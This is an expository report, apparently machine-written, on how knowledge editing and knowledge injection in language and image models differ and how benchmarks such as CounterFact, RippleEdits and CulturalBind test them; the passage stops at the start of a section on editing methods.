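# Knowledge editing and knowledge injection in neural networks: how they differ and how each is tested

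## What it means to overwrite an association or to teach a new one

Knowledge editing and knowledge injection both change what a trained neural network answers without retraining it from scratch. Editing replaces an answer that the network already gives. For example, a language model that names Paris Saint-Germain as Lionel Messi's football club should name Inter Miami instead. Injection adds a fact or concept that the network lacked, such as the birth date of a baseball player who became known only after its training ended. Developers want both kinds of change because training a large model is expensive, and facts change and new ones appear after training ends. Researchers often use one name for the two, and often the same methods and test sets. But the two need different checks, because an edit has to replace an existing association and an injection, in principle, does not.

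### What a network holds and how it shows

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights. A large language model has billions of them. Training starts with arbitrary weights and adjusts them over a vast body of text so that the network gets better at predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. The network acquires facts as a by-product of this process. For example, weights that favour "Paris" make it better at predicting the word after "The capital of France is". *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) describes the result as knowledge that this first long training, called pre-training, encodes implicitly in the weights. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reviews a good deal of work that traces factual recall to particular layers, and also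 reports doubts that those layers "store" facts in any ordinary sense. Either way, the network has no entry for a fact that someone could look up and correct. To find out what a network holds, an experimenter must question it and examine its output, or study its intermediate computations.

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (France, capital, Paris). The subject and relation make up the question, and the object is the answer. A triple describes the world, or a database about it. An association is the matching link inside a network, from the question to whatever answer the network gives. A network can lack an association for a true triple or have a firm one for a false triple.

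How firm an association is shows in probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the probability of a whole answer *a* to a question *q* is a product:

P(a | q) = P(a₁ | q) × P(a₂ | q, a₁) × … × P(aₙ | q, a₁ … aₙ₋₁)

Suppose a model is asked where the Empire State Building is. If it gives "New" a probability of 0.6, then "York" 0.9, then "City" 0.5, the probability of "New York City" is the product, 0.27. "NYC" and "Manhattan" have their own probabilities, so we learn rather little from a single printed answer. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter measure. They pair every correct answer with every plausible wrong one and calculate the fraction of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. With two correct phrasings and three wrong cities, there are six pairs, and a model that ranks five of them correctly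 scores 5/6. The model's degree of knowledge of that triple is its average score across different wordings of the question, and a score of 1 counts as perfect knowledge.

The measure can also be used to compare what a network outputs with what its internal states contain. Gekhman and colleagues asked three open models of seven to nine billion weights about 1,700 questions, and trained a simple classifier to tell right answers from wrong ones by the models' internal activity. On average, the classifier ranked answers 40 percent better, in relative terms, than the models' own output probabilities did (57 percent for Gemma, 14 percent for Llama). For 9 percent of the questions, it ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. The study covers only four relations and one wording per question, and a classifier that can read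 a fact from a network's activity does not prove that the network can use it. Still, a fact missing from a model's answers may already be in its weights. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) separates encoding from recall more directly, by giving a model the original Wikipedia text up to the missing name and letting it finish the sentence. A model may complete the sentence correctly but fail to answer the plain question.

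The basic method for overwriting an association or teaching a new one is fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of chosen examples. For each example, the procedure computes a loss, typically −log P(a | q), which is large when the desired answer is improbable. It then calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. After enough repetitions, the desired answer becomes the probable one. *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) names two drawbacks. Fine-tuning can still require heavy computation, and because nothing constrains how the weights change, the network may overfit to the new examples and lose knowledge it had. The loss contains no term for the original answer, so the same formula is used to replace "Paris" and to teach a birth date that was never in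 the network's training data. The difference between overwriting and teaching must therefore come from what the weights held beforehand.

### Replacement and addition, defined

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, build their definition on exactly this point. They write a triple as (e, r, o), where e is the subject, and distinguish two types of edit by what the model encodes before the change. A modification updates the object of a fact that the model already encodes:

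(e, r, o) → (e, r, o*)

An injection adds a fact that the model does not encode. Its form depends on the relation. Where a subject can have only one object, as with a date of birth, the injection fills an empty slot:

(e, r, ∅) → (e, r, o*)

Where a subject can have several, as with siblings or occupations, the injection lengthens a list:

(e, r, {o₁, …, oₙ}) → (e, r, {o₁, …, oₙ, o*})

The third form is easy to get wrong. A method that treats every relation as having only one value will overwrite the existing siblings when it adds a new one, and a test that checks only for the new name will count the edit as a success.

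None of the three forms specifies what should happen to everything else. Zhang, Yao and colleagues require the edited model to behave as before on every other piece of knowledge. Taken literally, this is too strict, since a footballer who changes clubs may also change leagues and countries. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires answers that follow logically from the changed fact to change too, and only unrelated answers to stay the same. *A Dual-Axis Taxonomy of Knowledge Editing for LLMs* (Salehoof, Ramezani and colleagues, 2025) uses a narrower scope, in which the model gives the new answer to the original question and its paraphrases and behaves as before on all other inputs. These definitions agree on simple cases, such as an example from *ALOE* (2026) in which an edit to someone's birthplace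 should change the answer to every rewording of the birthplace question but not the answer about the person's employer. They differ on facts that depend on the edited one, which is why some benchmarks test for such "ripple effects" separately.

### Four cases

The two types of change divide further by whether the original answer was true and whether the network had been trained on the subject at all. The last case below has two rows, one for text and one for images.

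| Case | Example | Must appear | Must disappear | Must stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing a known true answer | Capital of France, from Paris to London | London, for every wording of the question | Paris as the answer | The capitals of other countries; facts about France that do not depend on its capital |
| Correcting a known wrong answer | Capital of Germany, from Frankfurt to Berlin | Berlin | Frankfurt as the capital | Frankfurt as a German city |
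| Adding a fact about a known subject | One more sibling for the musician Prince | The new name among his siblings | Nothing | Tyka Nelson as his sister; his mother's name |
| Teaching a new entity | The baseball pitcher Sawyer Gipson-Long | His birth date, nationality and profession | Nothing but guesses | Facts about other players and people with similar names |
| Teaching a new visual concept | An instrument unfamiliar to the network | Its name, for photographs not used in the teaching | The label the network used for it before | That label, for the things it does fit |

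The France example comes from Cohen and colleagues, who make such requests by drawing a false object of the same type as the true one. Zhang, Yao and colleagues call this kind of modification "disruption" and consider it the harder kind, because a false answer starts with a lower score than the true one. The closest practical case is an answer that was true during training but is now out of date, such as Messi's club. Even then, the old answer should not disappear completely. Paris Saint-Germain is no longer the right answer to "Which team does Messi play for?", but it should still come up when someone asks about his career. *In Praise of Stubbornness* (Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point with the example of Pluto. People who learned that it no longer counted as a planet did not forget that it once had. A triple without a date cannot distinguish what was once true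 from what is true now.

Correcting a mistake is written in the same notation but probably requires a smaller change to the network. If a model names Frankfurt as the capital of Germany, its training text must still have paired Germany with Berlin many times. The edit may only have to strengthen that existing association, which fits the finding of Gekhman and colleagues that models hold correct answers they do not give. Salehoof and colleagues define all editing this way, with each request consisting of an input for which the model's present output is incorrect and the right output. Experiments have not always met this definition. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, point out that the common datasets do not ensure that the model answers wrongly before the edit. If it was already right, a correct answer afterwards is no evidence of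 a correction. Their benchmark, HalluEditBench, tests methods on errors that models actually make.

For the added sibling, Cohen and colleagues simulate a change in which Prince gains a brother called Nicholas Carminowe. The model should then also give Prince as a sibling of Carminowe, and it should keep Tyka Nelson on Prince's list of siblings. In the empty-slot case, the model never learned the fact, such as the birth date of a person it otherwise has facts about. The slot marked ∅ is not strictly empty, because the probabilities of the possible next tokens always add up to one. The model will still produce some date, or perhaps a refusal, and the new fact has to replace that output. In practice, this case differs from the Frankfurt case in how firm the existing answer is, since a guess changes with the wording of the question, whereas an established wrong answer comes back each time. The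 experimenter has to choose how firm an answer must be before the model counts as "holding" it.

Entities that are new to the model avoid most of this trouble. In *SELF-TUNING*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024) took their examples from Wikipedia pages created in September and October 2023, after the 2022 training cut-off of the Llama 2 models they studied. The page on Gipson-Long gives his date of birth as December 12, 1997 and his profession as baseball pitcher. Teaching a model about a new person means attaching several associations at once to a name that has none. Yet before any teaching, the seven-billion-weight Llama 2 matched the reference answer exactly on 2.87 percent of the questions about such people, presumably through lucky guesses and hints in the names, so an injection test should not assume a baseline of zero. Clemente and colleagues invented their subjects. They turned the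 statement that the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is French into one that Sylvan Myrthil's mother tongue is "Sylvan". The two sentences have the same structure, but only Darrieux is real, so such pairs are useful for comparing the two kinds of change.

Teaching a network a new visual concept usually involves some overwriting, because a photograph nearly always resembles something the network can already name. For example, a model that used to call an unfamiliar instrument a lute must stop doing so while still recognizing actual lutes. *Uncovering Entity Identity Confusion in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) distinguishes the binding between an image and an entity (who is this?) from facts that connect one entity to another (where was she born?). Changing the binding of a photograph from one person to another is an overwrite, and it should leave both people's birthplaces unchanged.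 Teaching a concept is a larger task than rebinding one photograph. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) aims for an association that holds across instances of a category, so it tests the edited model on images of the concept that the model did not see during the edit. It also tests whether a model that has learned to recognize the concept can describe its appearance without an image.

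### The same request in two networks

Cohen and colleagues state that whether an edit is a modification or an injection depends on what the model captured before the edit. For example, the request "Messi plays for Inter Miami" replaces an answer in a model trained while he was at Paris Saint-Germain, fills a gap in a model with no association for his club, and changes nothing in a model trained on later news.

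Data from Cohen and colleagues show how much models differ. When testing an edit, they kept only the questions about surrounding facts that the model had answered correctly beforehand. For subjects drawn at random, 33 percent of the questions passed this filter with GPT-2 XL, a model of 1.5 billion weights from 2019, and 74 percent with the far larger GPT-3. For popular subjects the figures were 71 and 94 percent. Cohen and colleagues conclude that obscure entities are unsuitable for testing modifications, since models often hold nothing about them to modify. Clemente and colleagues ran into the same limit with the smallest GPT-2, from which they could extract only about 600 of the roughly 17,000 facts in their main dataset. For most of the dataset, then, there was no true answer to replace. These models are old and small, and current ones hold far more facts, but every model lacks some.

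Telling whether an edit teaches or overwrites requires checking what the model answers beforehand. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) sorted facts by how reliably a model produces them, and *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (2025) adopts a simplified version. The simplified version puts different sets of worked examples before each question and estimates how often the model answers correctly. A fact is HighlyKnown if the model always gets it right, MaybeKnown if it sometimes does, and Unknown if it never does. This scheme works well for choosing facts to teach, but it is less suited to telling teaching from overwriting, because Unknown covers both a model that guesses differently each time and one that always gives the same wrong answer, such as "Frankfurt". Separating these cases also requires recording the wrong answers. Clemente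 and colleagues use categories closer to this distinction, classing information as novel, familiar or dissonant for a given model, where dissonant information conflicts with something the model holds.

### Two lines of work and a tangle of terms

Knowledge editing and knowledge injection have separate histories. Salehoof and colleagues credit Sinitsin and colleagues with introducing model editing through Editable Training (2020), which aimed to correct chosen misclassifications without changing other outputs. Wang and colleagues trace editing to slightly earlier work on networks that generate images. For facts in language models, *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) starts with the constrained fine-tuning of Zhu and colleagues in 2020, which changed particular facts while limiting the effect on others. It then follows the work to the learned editors of De Cao and colleagues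 in 2021 and Mitchell and colleagues soon after, in which a second network learns to produce the weight change. Injection began as a way to give a pre-trained model more knowledge than it had retained from its training text. Dhankhar, Baha and Saparov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for HyperNetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models*, trace the term to ERNIE, K-BERT and K-Adapter, systems from 2019 to 2021 that added structured knowledge to language models. The term later came to include fine-tuning on ordinary text, and Zhang, Peng and colleagues describe continued pre-training on new documents as the main approach.

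Although editing and injection have separate histories, many authors use "inject" for any update. Wang and colleagues refer to the triple to be "injected", then define the edit as replacing one object with another. *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (2026) describes "forcibly injecting" a fact that contradicts what the model held, which is overwriting. Even Cohen and colleagues, who drew the distinction, describe standard evaluation as testing whether a fact "has been successfully injected".

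Other sources treat one activity as part of the other, but they disagree about which is broader. *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime* (2025) lists model editing as one of three ways to inject new knowledge, along with continued training and supplying the text in the prompt. An appendix to *SELF-TUNING* also treats editing as part of injection research. For Zhang, Yao and colleagues, editing is the broader term and covers insertion, modification and erasure. *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* (2026) uses the term the same way. In *MindBridge*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) allow the original object of an edit to be empty, so an edit can add a new association.

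Other papers draw the distinction differently. Dhankhar and colleagues distinguish injection from editing by the task. They define injection as teaching a model a body of knowledge from a corpus, whether or not its earlier training included some of it. *DIEKÆ* (Galatolo, Beloucif and Winkle, 2024) contrasts editing with "augmentation", in which the model receives the relevant knowledge along with each question. An edited model answers without that help. This second distinction is useful for engineers, but it does not settle whether an old answer had to be replaced.

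Because of these differences, a high "injection success" rate may come from facts for which the network had no prior answer, from facts that replaced a firmly held answer, or from an unreported mixture. The definition of Cohen and colleagues avoids this ambiguity, and this report follows it from here on. To *overwrite* is to replace an answer that the network already holds, whether true or false; this is the core case of knowledge editing. *Injection* is adding a fact or concept that the network did not hold. The *original answer* is what the network gave before the change, and the *new answer* is what it should give afterwards. Where a study uses one of these words for the other kind of change, this report classifies the change by the model's state before the edit, if the study recorded it.

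## The counterfactual label swap and when it forces an overwrite

Studying overwriting requires edits that replace something the network already holds. Finding out what each model holds takes work, so many experiments use the counterfactual label swap instead. They start from a true fact that the model has probably learned and edit the model to give a false answer of the same type, such as London as the capital of France. The swap forces an overwrite only if the model holds the true answer. For the best-known set of swaps, the two models described below usually don't.

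### How to build a swap

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced CounterFact, a set of 21,919 swaps that became one of the standard benchmarks for editing facts in language models. Each record begins with a true triple from ParaRel, an existing collection of facts and hand-written sentence templates. One triple places Gazi University in Ankara. Meng and colleagues drew the false answer at random, with weights, from all the objects that ParaRel lists for the same relation, which in this case produced Glasgow. Drawing from the same relation means that one place replaces another, but the resulting request is not always clear. One record has Frank Jakobsen playing "pastoral", meaning pastoral music, and after the edit some models wrote about landscapes.

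The next step is to write the prompts from templates with a gap for the subject, such as "{} plays the sport of". One template becomes the edit prompt, and two others with the same meaning test whether the edit holds when the prompt is reworded. Ten more prompts repeat the question for "neighbours", other subjects that share the original answer. If an edit makes the model place the Eiffel Tower outside Paris, for example, the model should still place the Louvre and the Champs-Élysées in Paris. Meng and colleagues preferred neighbours to randomly chosen facts because a network represents similar subjects in similar ways, so an edit is most likely to affect them too. The last group of prompts starts a passage about the subject for the model to continue. The continuation should resemble Wikipedia articles about subjects for which the new answer is true.

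The model should also give the false answer a low probability before the edit. Meng and colleagues wanted this because Hase and colleagues had observed in 2021 that models often already gave a high score to the target answers in editing benchmarks. Meng and colleagues describe no step that removes unsuitable records for a particular model, but their figures for unedited models show that the random draw usually worked. GPT-2 XL gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in 22.2 percent of cases, and GPT-J, a model of six billion weights from 2021, did so in 16.3 percent.

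Cohen and colleagues used nearly the same method to build RANDOM and POPULAR, two of the three parts of RippleEdits, their benchmark for facts that depend on an edit. For each relation, they sampled up to 100,000 triples from Wikidata, a public database of facts, collected the objects, and picked one that differed from the true object. The two parts differ in their subjects. For RANDOM, Cohen and colleagues sorted Wikidata's entities into ten equal groups by number of recorded facts and sampled from every group. For POPULAR, they took only subjects whose Wikipedia page was among the 1,000 most viewed in at least one month from 2020 to 2022. Subjects averaged about 7,400 page views a day in POPULAR and 68 in RANDOM. Each part has 1,000 edits.

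The third part, RECENT, contains no swaps. Its 2,000 edits are real triples that changed in Wikidata during a period of 250 days after July 2022, and each edit is meant to make the model give the listed object. Cohen and colleagues treat these as injections because they assume the model's training ended before the facts existed. That assumption is reasonable but can fail, since someone can enter a fact in Wikidata long after it became true, and a model may already know an old fact that was added only in 2022.

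### Why the new answer is false

The main advantage of a false answer is that the model is unlikely to give it already. By contrast, the requested answers are true in the version of zsRE that Meng and colleagues used. zsRE is an older question-answering dataset that researchers adapted for editing. In one record, the requested answer is that the Panzer 58, a Swiss tank, was commissioned in 1958, which a model may well be able to say before the edit.

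In *Long-form evaluation of model editing*, Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues (2024) measured how often a model already holds the answer an edit is meant to introduce. They tested two models on 100 random edits from each dataset before changing anything. For zsRE edits that asked for true answers, GPT-J already held the new answer in 38 percent of cases and Llama-2-7b-chat in 58 percent. For CounterFact the figures were 0 and 2 percent, so the swap almost always produced an answer the model did not already hold.

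Another advantage is that the model usually knows the words involved. CounterFact uses only 749 different objects for its 21,919 records, an average of about 29 records per object, and many are familiar cities, countries, companies or professions. A model that fails to place Gazi University in Glasgow has probably met Glasgow many times in training, so the failure concerns the link between the two, which is what the experimenter wants to study. The objects in RippleEdits are less reliably familiar. To illustrate a swap, it replaces Melinda Gates as the spouse of Bill Gates with Ricciarda Cybo Malaspina, a name from a noble family of early modern Italy. A model may have to learn about the new spouse as well as drop the old one.

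Finally, researchers can use the same dataset of edit requests for every model, without first questioning each one to find out which of its answers need changing. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* acknowledges this advantage even though it argues against swaps. This matters a good deal in a field that tests many methods on many models. A program can also generate as many swaps as anyone needs.

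### Moving a concept in an image classifier

In an image classifier the swap is literal, because the network chooses from a fixed list of labels. Ropinski and Kranz (2026), in *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming*, had large language models make such swaps through weight-space programming, in which a language model works as an agent that inspects another network's weights and changes them directly, without training it. The two main editors were GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

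In a relabelling request, the editor must move one concept from its present class *y* to a target class *t*. The concept is a bird species in Waterbirds, which has two classes, and a fine category in CIFAR-100, where the fine categories are grouped into 20 broader classes. The editor receives five "support" images of the concept, labelled with the new class, and 64 "reference" images of other things, labelled with the network's current predictions, which should not change. It sees only how the network responds to the images, not the images themselves. It may run the network 20 times, read weights 30 times and make eight edits. Ropinski and Kranz then score the result on images that the editor did not have.

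Most edits change the classifier's last layer, or "head". The earlier layers turn an image into a list of numbers called features, *f*. The head is a table of weights, *W*, with a row for each class and a column for each feature. A class's score is its row multiplied by the features and added up, plus a constant, and the class with the highest score wins. Ropinski and Kranz describe a typical relabelling edit like this:

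W′ = W₀ + β(e_t − e_y)dᵀ

Here *d* is a pattern of features that is strong in the support images and weak in the reference images. Because of the term e_t − e_y, the edit adds β times *d* to the row for the target class *t* and subtracts the same amount from the row for the source class *y*. W₀ is the head before this step. In one version, W₀ is the original *W* and *d* marks the eight features that differ most, so the edit changes only 16 numbers. In the other, *d* is the full average difference between the two sets of images, and W₀ is *W* with the component along *d* removed from every class's row.

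The factor β sets how strongly the edit shifts the scores. Suppose that class *y* leads class *t* by an average of 3 points on the support images, and that the pattern *d* has an average strength of 2 in those images. With β = 1, the score for *t* rises by 2 and the score for *y* falls by 2, so *t* now leads by 1. An image in which the pattern has a strength of only 0.1 shifts by 0.2 points in total, which will rarely change its label. The method works well to the extent that the features of the concept differ from those of everything else.

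Ropinski and Kranz used this formula to prepare networks for editing. Their Edit-Ready Training simulates such edits while the network learns and rewards it when the edits work on new images without disturbing others. The language models could make any edit, but Opus mostly made a similar one, changing only the two rows and, within them, only 2 to 8 percent of the features. The table gives Opus's results for the four relabelling settings. ResNet-18 and ViT-B/16 are common image classifier designs. Success is the share of the concept's test images that receive the new label, and the side effect is the share of other test images whose label changes.

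| Setting | Success, standard training | Side effect, standard training | Success, Edit-Ready Training | Side effect, Edit-Ready Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-18 | 51% | 10.1% | 73% | 10.7% |
| Waterbirds, ViT-B/16 | 39% | 5.9% | 85% | 8.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 71% | 3.5% | 72% | 4.6% |
| CIFAR-100, ViT-B/16 | 84% | 2.9% | 88% | 2.0% |

Preparation helped most where standard networks were hard to edit. Ropinski and Kranz also ran five settings that corrected errors. Across all nine settings, preparation raised success minus side effects from 0.60 to 0.72 for Opus and from 0.63 to 0.74 for Astra. An older method by Sinitsin and colleagues, which rehearses small training steps instead, scored 0.68 and 0.71, close enough that the difference could be chance. Each setting has only about eight requests per editor, so most differences between single settings are also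 uncertain. The edited networks lost an average of 3 to 4 points of overall accuracy with every training method.

These swaps are much more clearly overwrites than those in language models. The networks had trained on the concepts under their original labels, and in the settings in the table they classified 86 to 93 percent of test images correctly before the edit. A classifier also always gives one of its labels, so there is never a missing answer for the edit to fill in. The Waterbirds results need a small correction because there are only two classes. If the network misclassified an image of the species before the edit, it had already given that image the "new" label, and the success score counts it. The standard networks misclassified about one test image in eight overall, so part of the 39 and 51 percent may not be due to the edit.

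The word "swap" can mislead here, because the request moves one concept into another class and does not exchange two labels. A full exchange is far easier. If w_y and w_t are the two rows of the head, the edit

W′ = W + (e_t − e_y)(w_y − w_t)ᵀ

makes the rows trade places. Together with a trade of the two constants, it turns every *y* into *t* and every *t* into *y* and leaves all other predictions alone. It needs no example images and destroys no information, since doing it again restores the original network. Moving a single species is harder because the editor has to separate it from the other species in its class. The swaps for language models are moves as well. CounterFact and RippleEdits may give France the capital London, but they do not give Britain the capital Paris in return, so two countries end up sharing a capital.

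### How often the model held the true answer

A swap displaces a true answer only if the model gave that answer before the edit. Rosati and colleagues also checked whether each model held the pre-edit statement. GPT-J did so for 8 percent of the CounterFact edits and Llama-2-7b-chat for 18 percent. With samples of 100, the actual shares could be about 4 to 15 percent for GPT-J and 12 to 27 percent for Llama. Even at the upper ends of these ranges, most of the edits did not displace a true answer.

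This need not conflict with the finding of Meng and colleagues that GPT-J preferred the true answer to the false one in about 84 percent of cases, because the two tests measure different things. Suppose a model gives "Istanbul" a probability of 20 percent as the location of Gazi University, "Ankara" 3 percent and "Glasgow" 0.1 percent. It ranks the true answer well above the false one, so the record looks like a proper swap, but the model's answer is "Istanbul". An edit that produces "Glasgow" has therefore replaced "Istanbul", which may be just a guess, and is little evidence of how hard it is to remove a well-learned "Ankara".

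The probabilities that Meng and colleagues report support the same conclusion. Across CounterFact, the true answer was more probable than the false one by an average of only 4.8 percentage points in GPT-2 XL and 7.2 in GPT-J. In a separate sample of facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly, the right answer had an average probability of 27 percent. A lead of about five points would be expected if the model held a minority of the facts firmly and only slightly preferred the true answer for the rest.

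The 8 and 18 percent figures probably understate what the models knew. A sentence like "Gazi University is located in" can continue correctly with "Turkey" or "the centre of", and Gekhman and colleagues showed that models hold some correct answers they do not produce. The other edits were not all injections, either. Rosati and colleagues count an edit as an update if the model held the original statement and as a new fact otherwise, even if the model always gave the same wrong answer, such as "Istanbul". Under this report's definition, replacing that answer is also an overwrite, so the percentages are best read as the minimum share of overwrites.

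These figures also come from two models, GPT-J from 2021 and Llama from 2023. Llama's share was more than double GPT-J's, and later models hold more facts, so their share should be higher. The choice of facts matters as much as the model. When Rosati and colleagues used zsRE questions and asked for a change from a true answer to a false one, GPT-J held the original answer in 38 percent of cases and Llama in 58 percent. But Llama also already held the new, false answer in 24 percent of those edits, so zsRE better meets the condition that the model holds the original answer and does worse on the condition that it doesn't already hold the new one.

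Cohen and colleagues built POPULAR partly for this reason, but their filter does not test whether the model gave the original answer to the edited question before the edit. It drops test questions that the model could not answer beforehand and keeps an edit only if the model gives the new answer afterwards. A model that can name the siblings of a singer's supposed new spouse might therefore pass the filter without ever having been able to name the real spouse.

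### Checking the model first

The remedy is a pre-edit check, in which the experimenter gives the model the edit prompt and several rewordings and records every answer, including the wrong ones.

| What the model answers before the edit | What the edit does |
|---|---|
| The original true answer, for every wording | Overwrites a true answer |
| The same wrong answer, for every wording | Overwrites a mistake |
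| Answers that vary, or a refusal | Injects a fact |
| The new answer | Nothing, so the record is no use as a test |

Some models will fall between the rows, for example by giving the true answer for three wordings out of five, so the experimenter should report the threshold. The check itself is simple, and Meng and colleagues ran one in the paper that introduced CounterFact. To study how GPT-2 XL recalls facts, they needed facts it really recalled, so they let it complete CounterFact prompts and kept 1,000 texts in which it named the correct object before any other capitalized word. For the editing tests, they used the dataset unfiltered.

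Asking a question takes much less computation than editing a network and testing it afterwards, so the main drawback is the loss of records. If 8 percent of CounterFact suits GPT-J, about 1,750 of the 21,919 records remain, and 18 percent leaves about 3,950 for Llama. That would still be enough for most experiments, but a small random sample would keep very few records. In the study by Rosati and colleagues, the results for true replacements on GPT-J come from about eight CounterFact edits.

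Filtering also leaves each model with a different set of records, and a model that knows more keeps harder or more obscure ones. A difference in scores between two models may then come from the records. The experimenter can use only the records that every model passes, but this set is smaller still and limited by what the weakest model knows. The remaining facts will also tend to be about famous subjects. According to Cohen and colleagues, edits to popular entities usually imply more changes elsewhere, so results for them may not apply to obscure ones.

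In many cases, it is better to keep all the records and use the check to report results separately for each kind of change. The main comparison between models can then still use the same requests, and the reader can see how much of a score comes from replacing answers. Rosati and colleagues did this and found that the kind of change made little difference to their ratings of longer texts but could make a large difference in tests of short answers. They recommend this sort of control for such tests.

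### What a false answer leaves undefined

The check ensures that there is something to overwrite, but it does not address a separate group of objections to the false answers themselves. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* gives the example of the nadaswaram, a South Indian wind instrument. If an edit teaches a model to call photographs of it "oboe", the request does not specify what the model should then call a photograph of a real oboe, so a test that includes real oboes has no agreed answer key.

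The simplest reply is to treat the edit as a move and state this explicitly. Real oboes remain oboes, and the label now covers two instruments. Ropinski and Kranz in effect do this, since their editors must leave the predictions for all other images unchanged, including those already in the target class. Language benchmarks could adopt the same rule, but CounterFact does not test it because its neighbours share the original answer. After an edit moves Gazi University to Glasgow, CounterFact checks other things in Ankara but not the things that really are in Glasgow. The rule also works better for labels than for meanings, because a model that has merged the two instruments has two candidate answers when asked where the oboe comes from.

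A false fact also contradicts other facts linked to it. Cohen and colleagues note that moving Rome from Italy to France would change, among other things, the country of the Colosseum and the language spoken in the city. Rosati and colleagues found such conflicts in text generated by edited models. After one edit placed the Dawa River in Malta, the model described it as a tributary of the Jubba, which it placed in Somalia.

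These contradictions do little harm when a test covers only the edited association, such as where the river is. They matter when a benchmark also tests what else should change, because one false statement doesn't determine what else would be true. If the capital of France is London, either the French government has moved to England or London has moved to France, and the two versions imply different answers about London's country and language. Cohen and colleagues wrote logical rules for 54 relations to give each test question a definite answer, though a model that answers differently may have followed another sensible reading.

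The contradictions can also affect a method that puts the new fact in the prompt instead of changing the weights. Cohen and colleagues began such prompts with "Imagine that" because a counterfactual may conflict with the model's existing knowledge. In one example from Rosati and colleagues, GPT-4 rejected the edit. This counts as a failure on the benchmark, but a user who types in a false statement would often want the model to reject it.

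A third objection is that real updates are rarely arbitrary. When a footballer changes clubs or a country elects a new president, the new answer is often already plausible to the model. Moving a university from Ankara to Glasgow would not be a realistic update. Many CounterFact edits change facts that cannot change at all, such as the birthplace of the musician Garth Knox or the company that created the video game *Sonic Drift 2*.

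The usual defence of counterfactual swaps is that an arbitrary answer makes the test harder, so a method that passes should handle ordinary updates too. This is probably right for the edited answer itself, but less convincing for side effects. Getting the model to prefer an implausible answer may take a larger change to the weights, which may disturb more of its other answers. A method could then look more damaging in a swap test than it would be in use. On the other hand, swaps don't test whether a method keeps the old answer for questions about the past, because in the counterfactual version the old answer was never true.

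Rosati and colleagues also raise the ethical concern that counterfactual datasets deliberately put misinformation into models, and that better methods for doing so could be misused. They suggest using factual corrections or edits in fictional settings instead. Fictional edits can replace counterfactual ones only if the model already knows the story. Changing Sherlock Holmes's address would overwrite a firm association without misleading anyone about the real world. A newly invented character has no original answer to overwrite, so an edit about one is an injection.

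### Edits built from a model's own errors

The other way to avoid false answers is to start from the model's own mistakes. Huang and colleagues did this for language models with HalluEditBench, and *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* does it for images with CulturalBind, a benchmark of 1,090 cultural concepts such as instruments, dishes and festivals. CulturalBind keeps a concept for editing only if the model fails to name it from a photograph, and it stores the model's wrong answer with the correct one. Because the new answer is always true, the edit doesn't rename real oboes or require any linked fact to become false.

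| Edit set | Original answer | New answer | What the design ensures about the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | True | False, from the same relation | Nothing for a particular model |
| RANDOM and POPULAR in RippleEdits | True | False, from the same relation | Nothing directly; POPULAR makes it likelier that the model knows the subject |
| RECENT in RippleEdits | None expected | True and recently recorded | The fact is probably newer than the model's training |
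| HalluEditBench | The model's own error | True | The model answers wrongly |
| CulturalBind | The model's own error | True | The model fails to name the concept |

Such sets have a built-in pre-edit check, but they have the same drawback, which is that the edits differ from model to model. CulturalBind has 871 edits for the four-billion-weight version of Qwen3-VL, 864 for the eight-billion version and 796 for the 12-billion-weight Gemma 3. The sets overlap by more than 90 percent, but the benchmark still bases its conclusions on comparing methods within one model and does not compare models by the same method. A new model also needs a new set.

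Different errors test different things, because the model may already hold part of what the edit is meant to supply. The smaller Qwen3-VL scored 56 out of 100 when asked to describe CulturalBind's concepts from their names but only 35 when asked to name them from photographs. So for many concepts, an edit has to connect an image to something the model can already describe. The methods in the benchmark nearly always made this connection for the photograph used in the edit. That is a useful repair, but it does not show whether a method can remove a true answer that the model learned from thousands of sentences, which is closer to what a developer needs when a well-known fact goes out of date.

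Correcting errors can succeed less often than making false swaps. Ropinski and Kranz tested both on CIFAR-100. In their correction task, the network confused one class with another, and the editor had eight labelled examples of the confusion. On networks with standard training, Opus corrected 61 percent of such errors with ResNet-18 and 62 percent with ViT-B/16, whereas its success rates for moving correctly learned concepts to a wrong class were 71 and 84 percent. Corrections had smaller side effects, at 1.4 and 0.4 percent against 3.5 and 2.9 percent, although the two tasks define side effects a little differently. Corrections probably succeed less often because the network confuses images whose features do not clearly separate the two classes, which leaves a small edit fewer distinguishing features to use. A concept that the network has learned well may have a distinct pattern of features,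 which the editor can redirect to any label.

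## How editing methods overwrite an association

An editing method takes a request, such as (Space Needle, located in, Paris), and changes the network, or adds something to it, to produce the new answer. The formulas below, like the fine-tuning loss, are the same for overwriting and injection. The methods differ mainly in how far the change spreads beyond the request.

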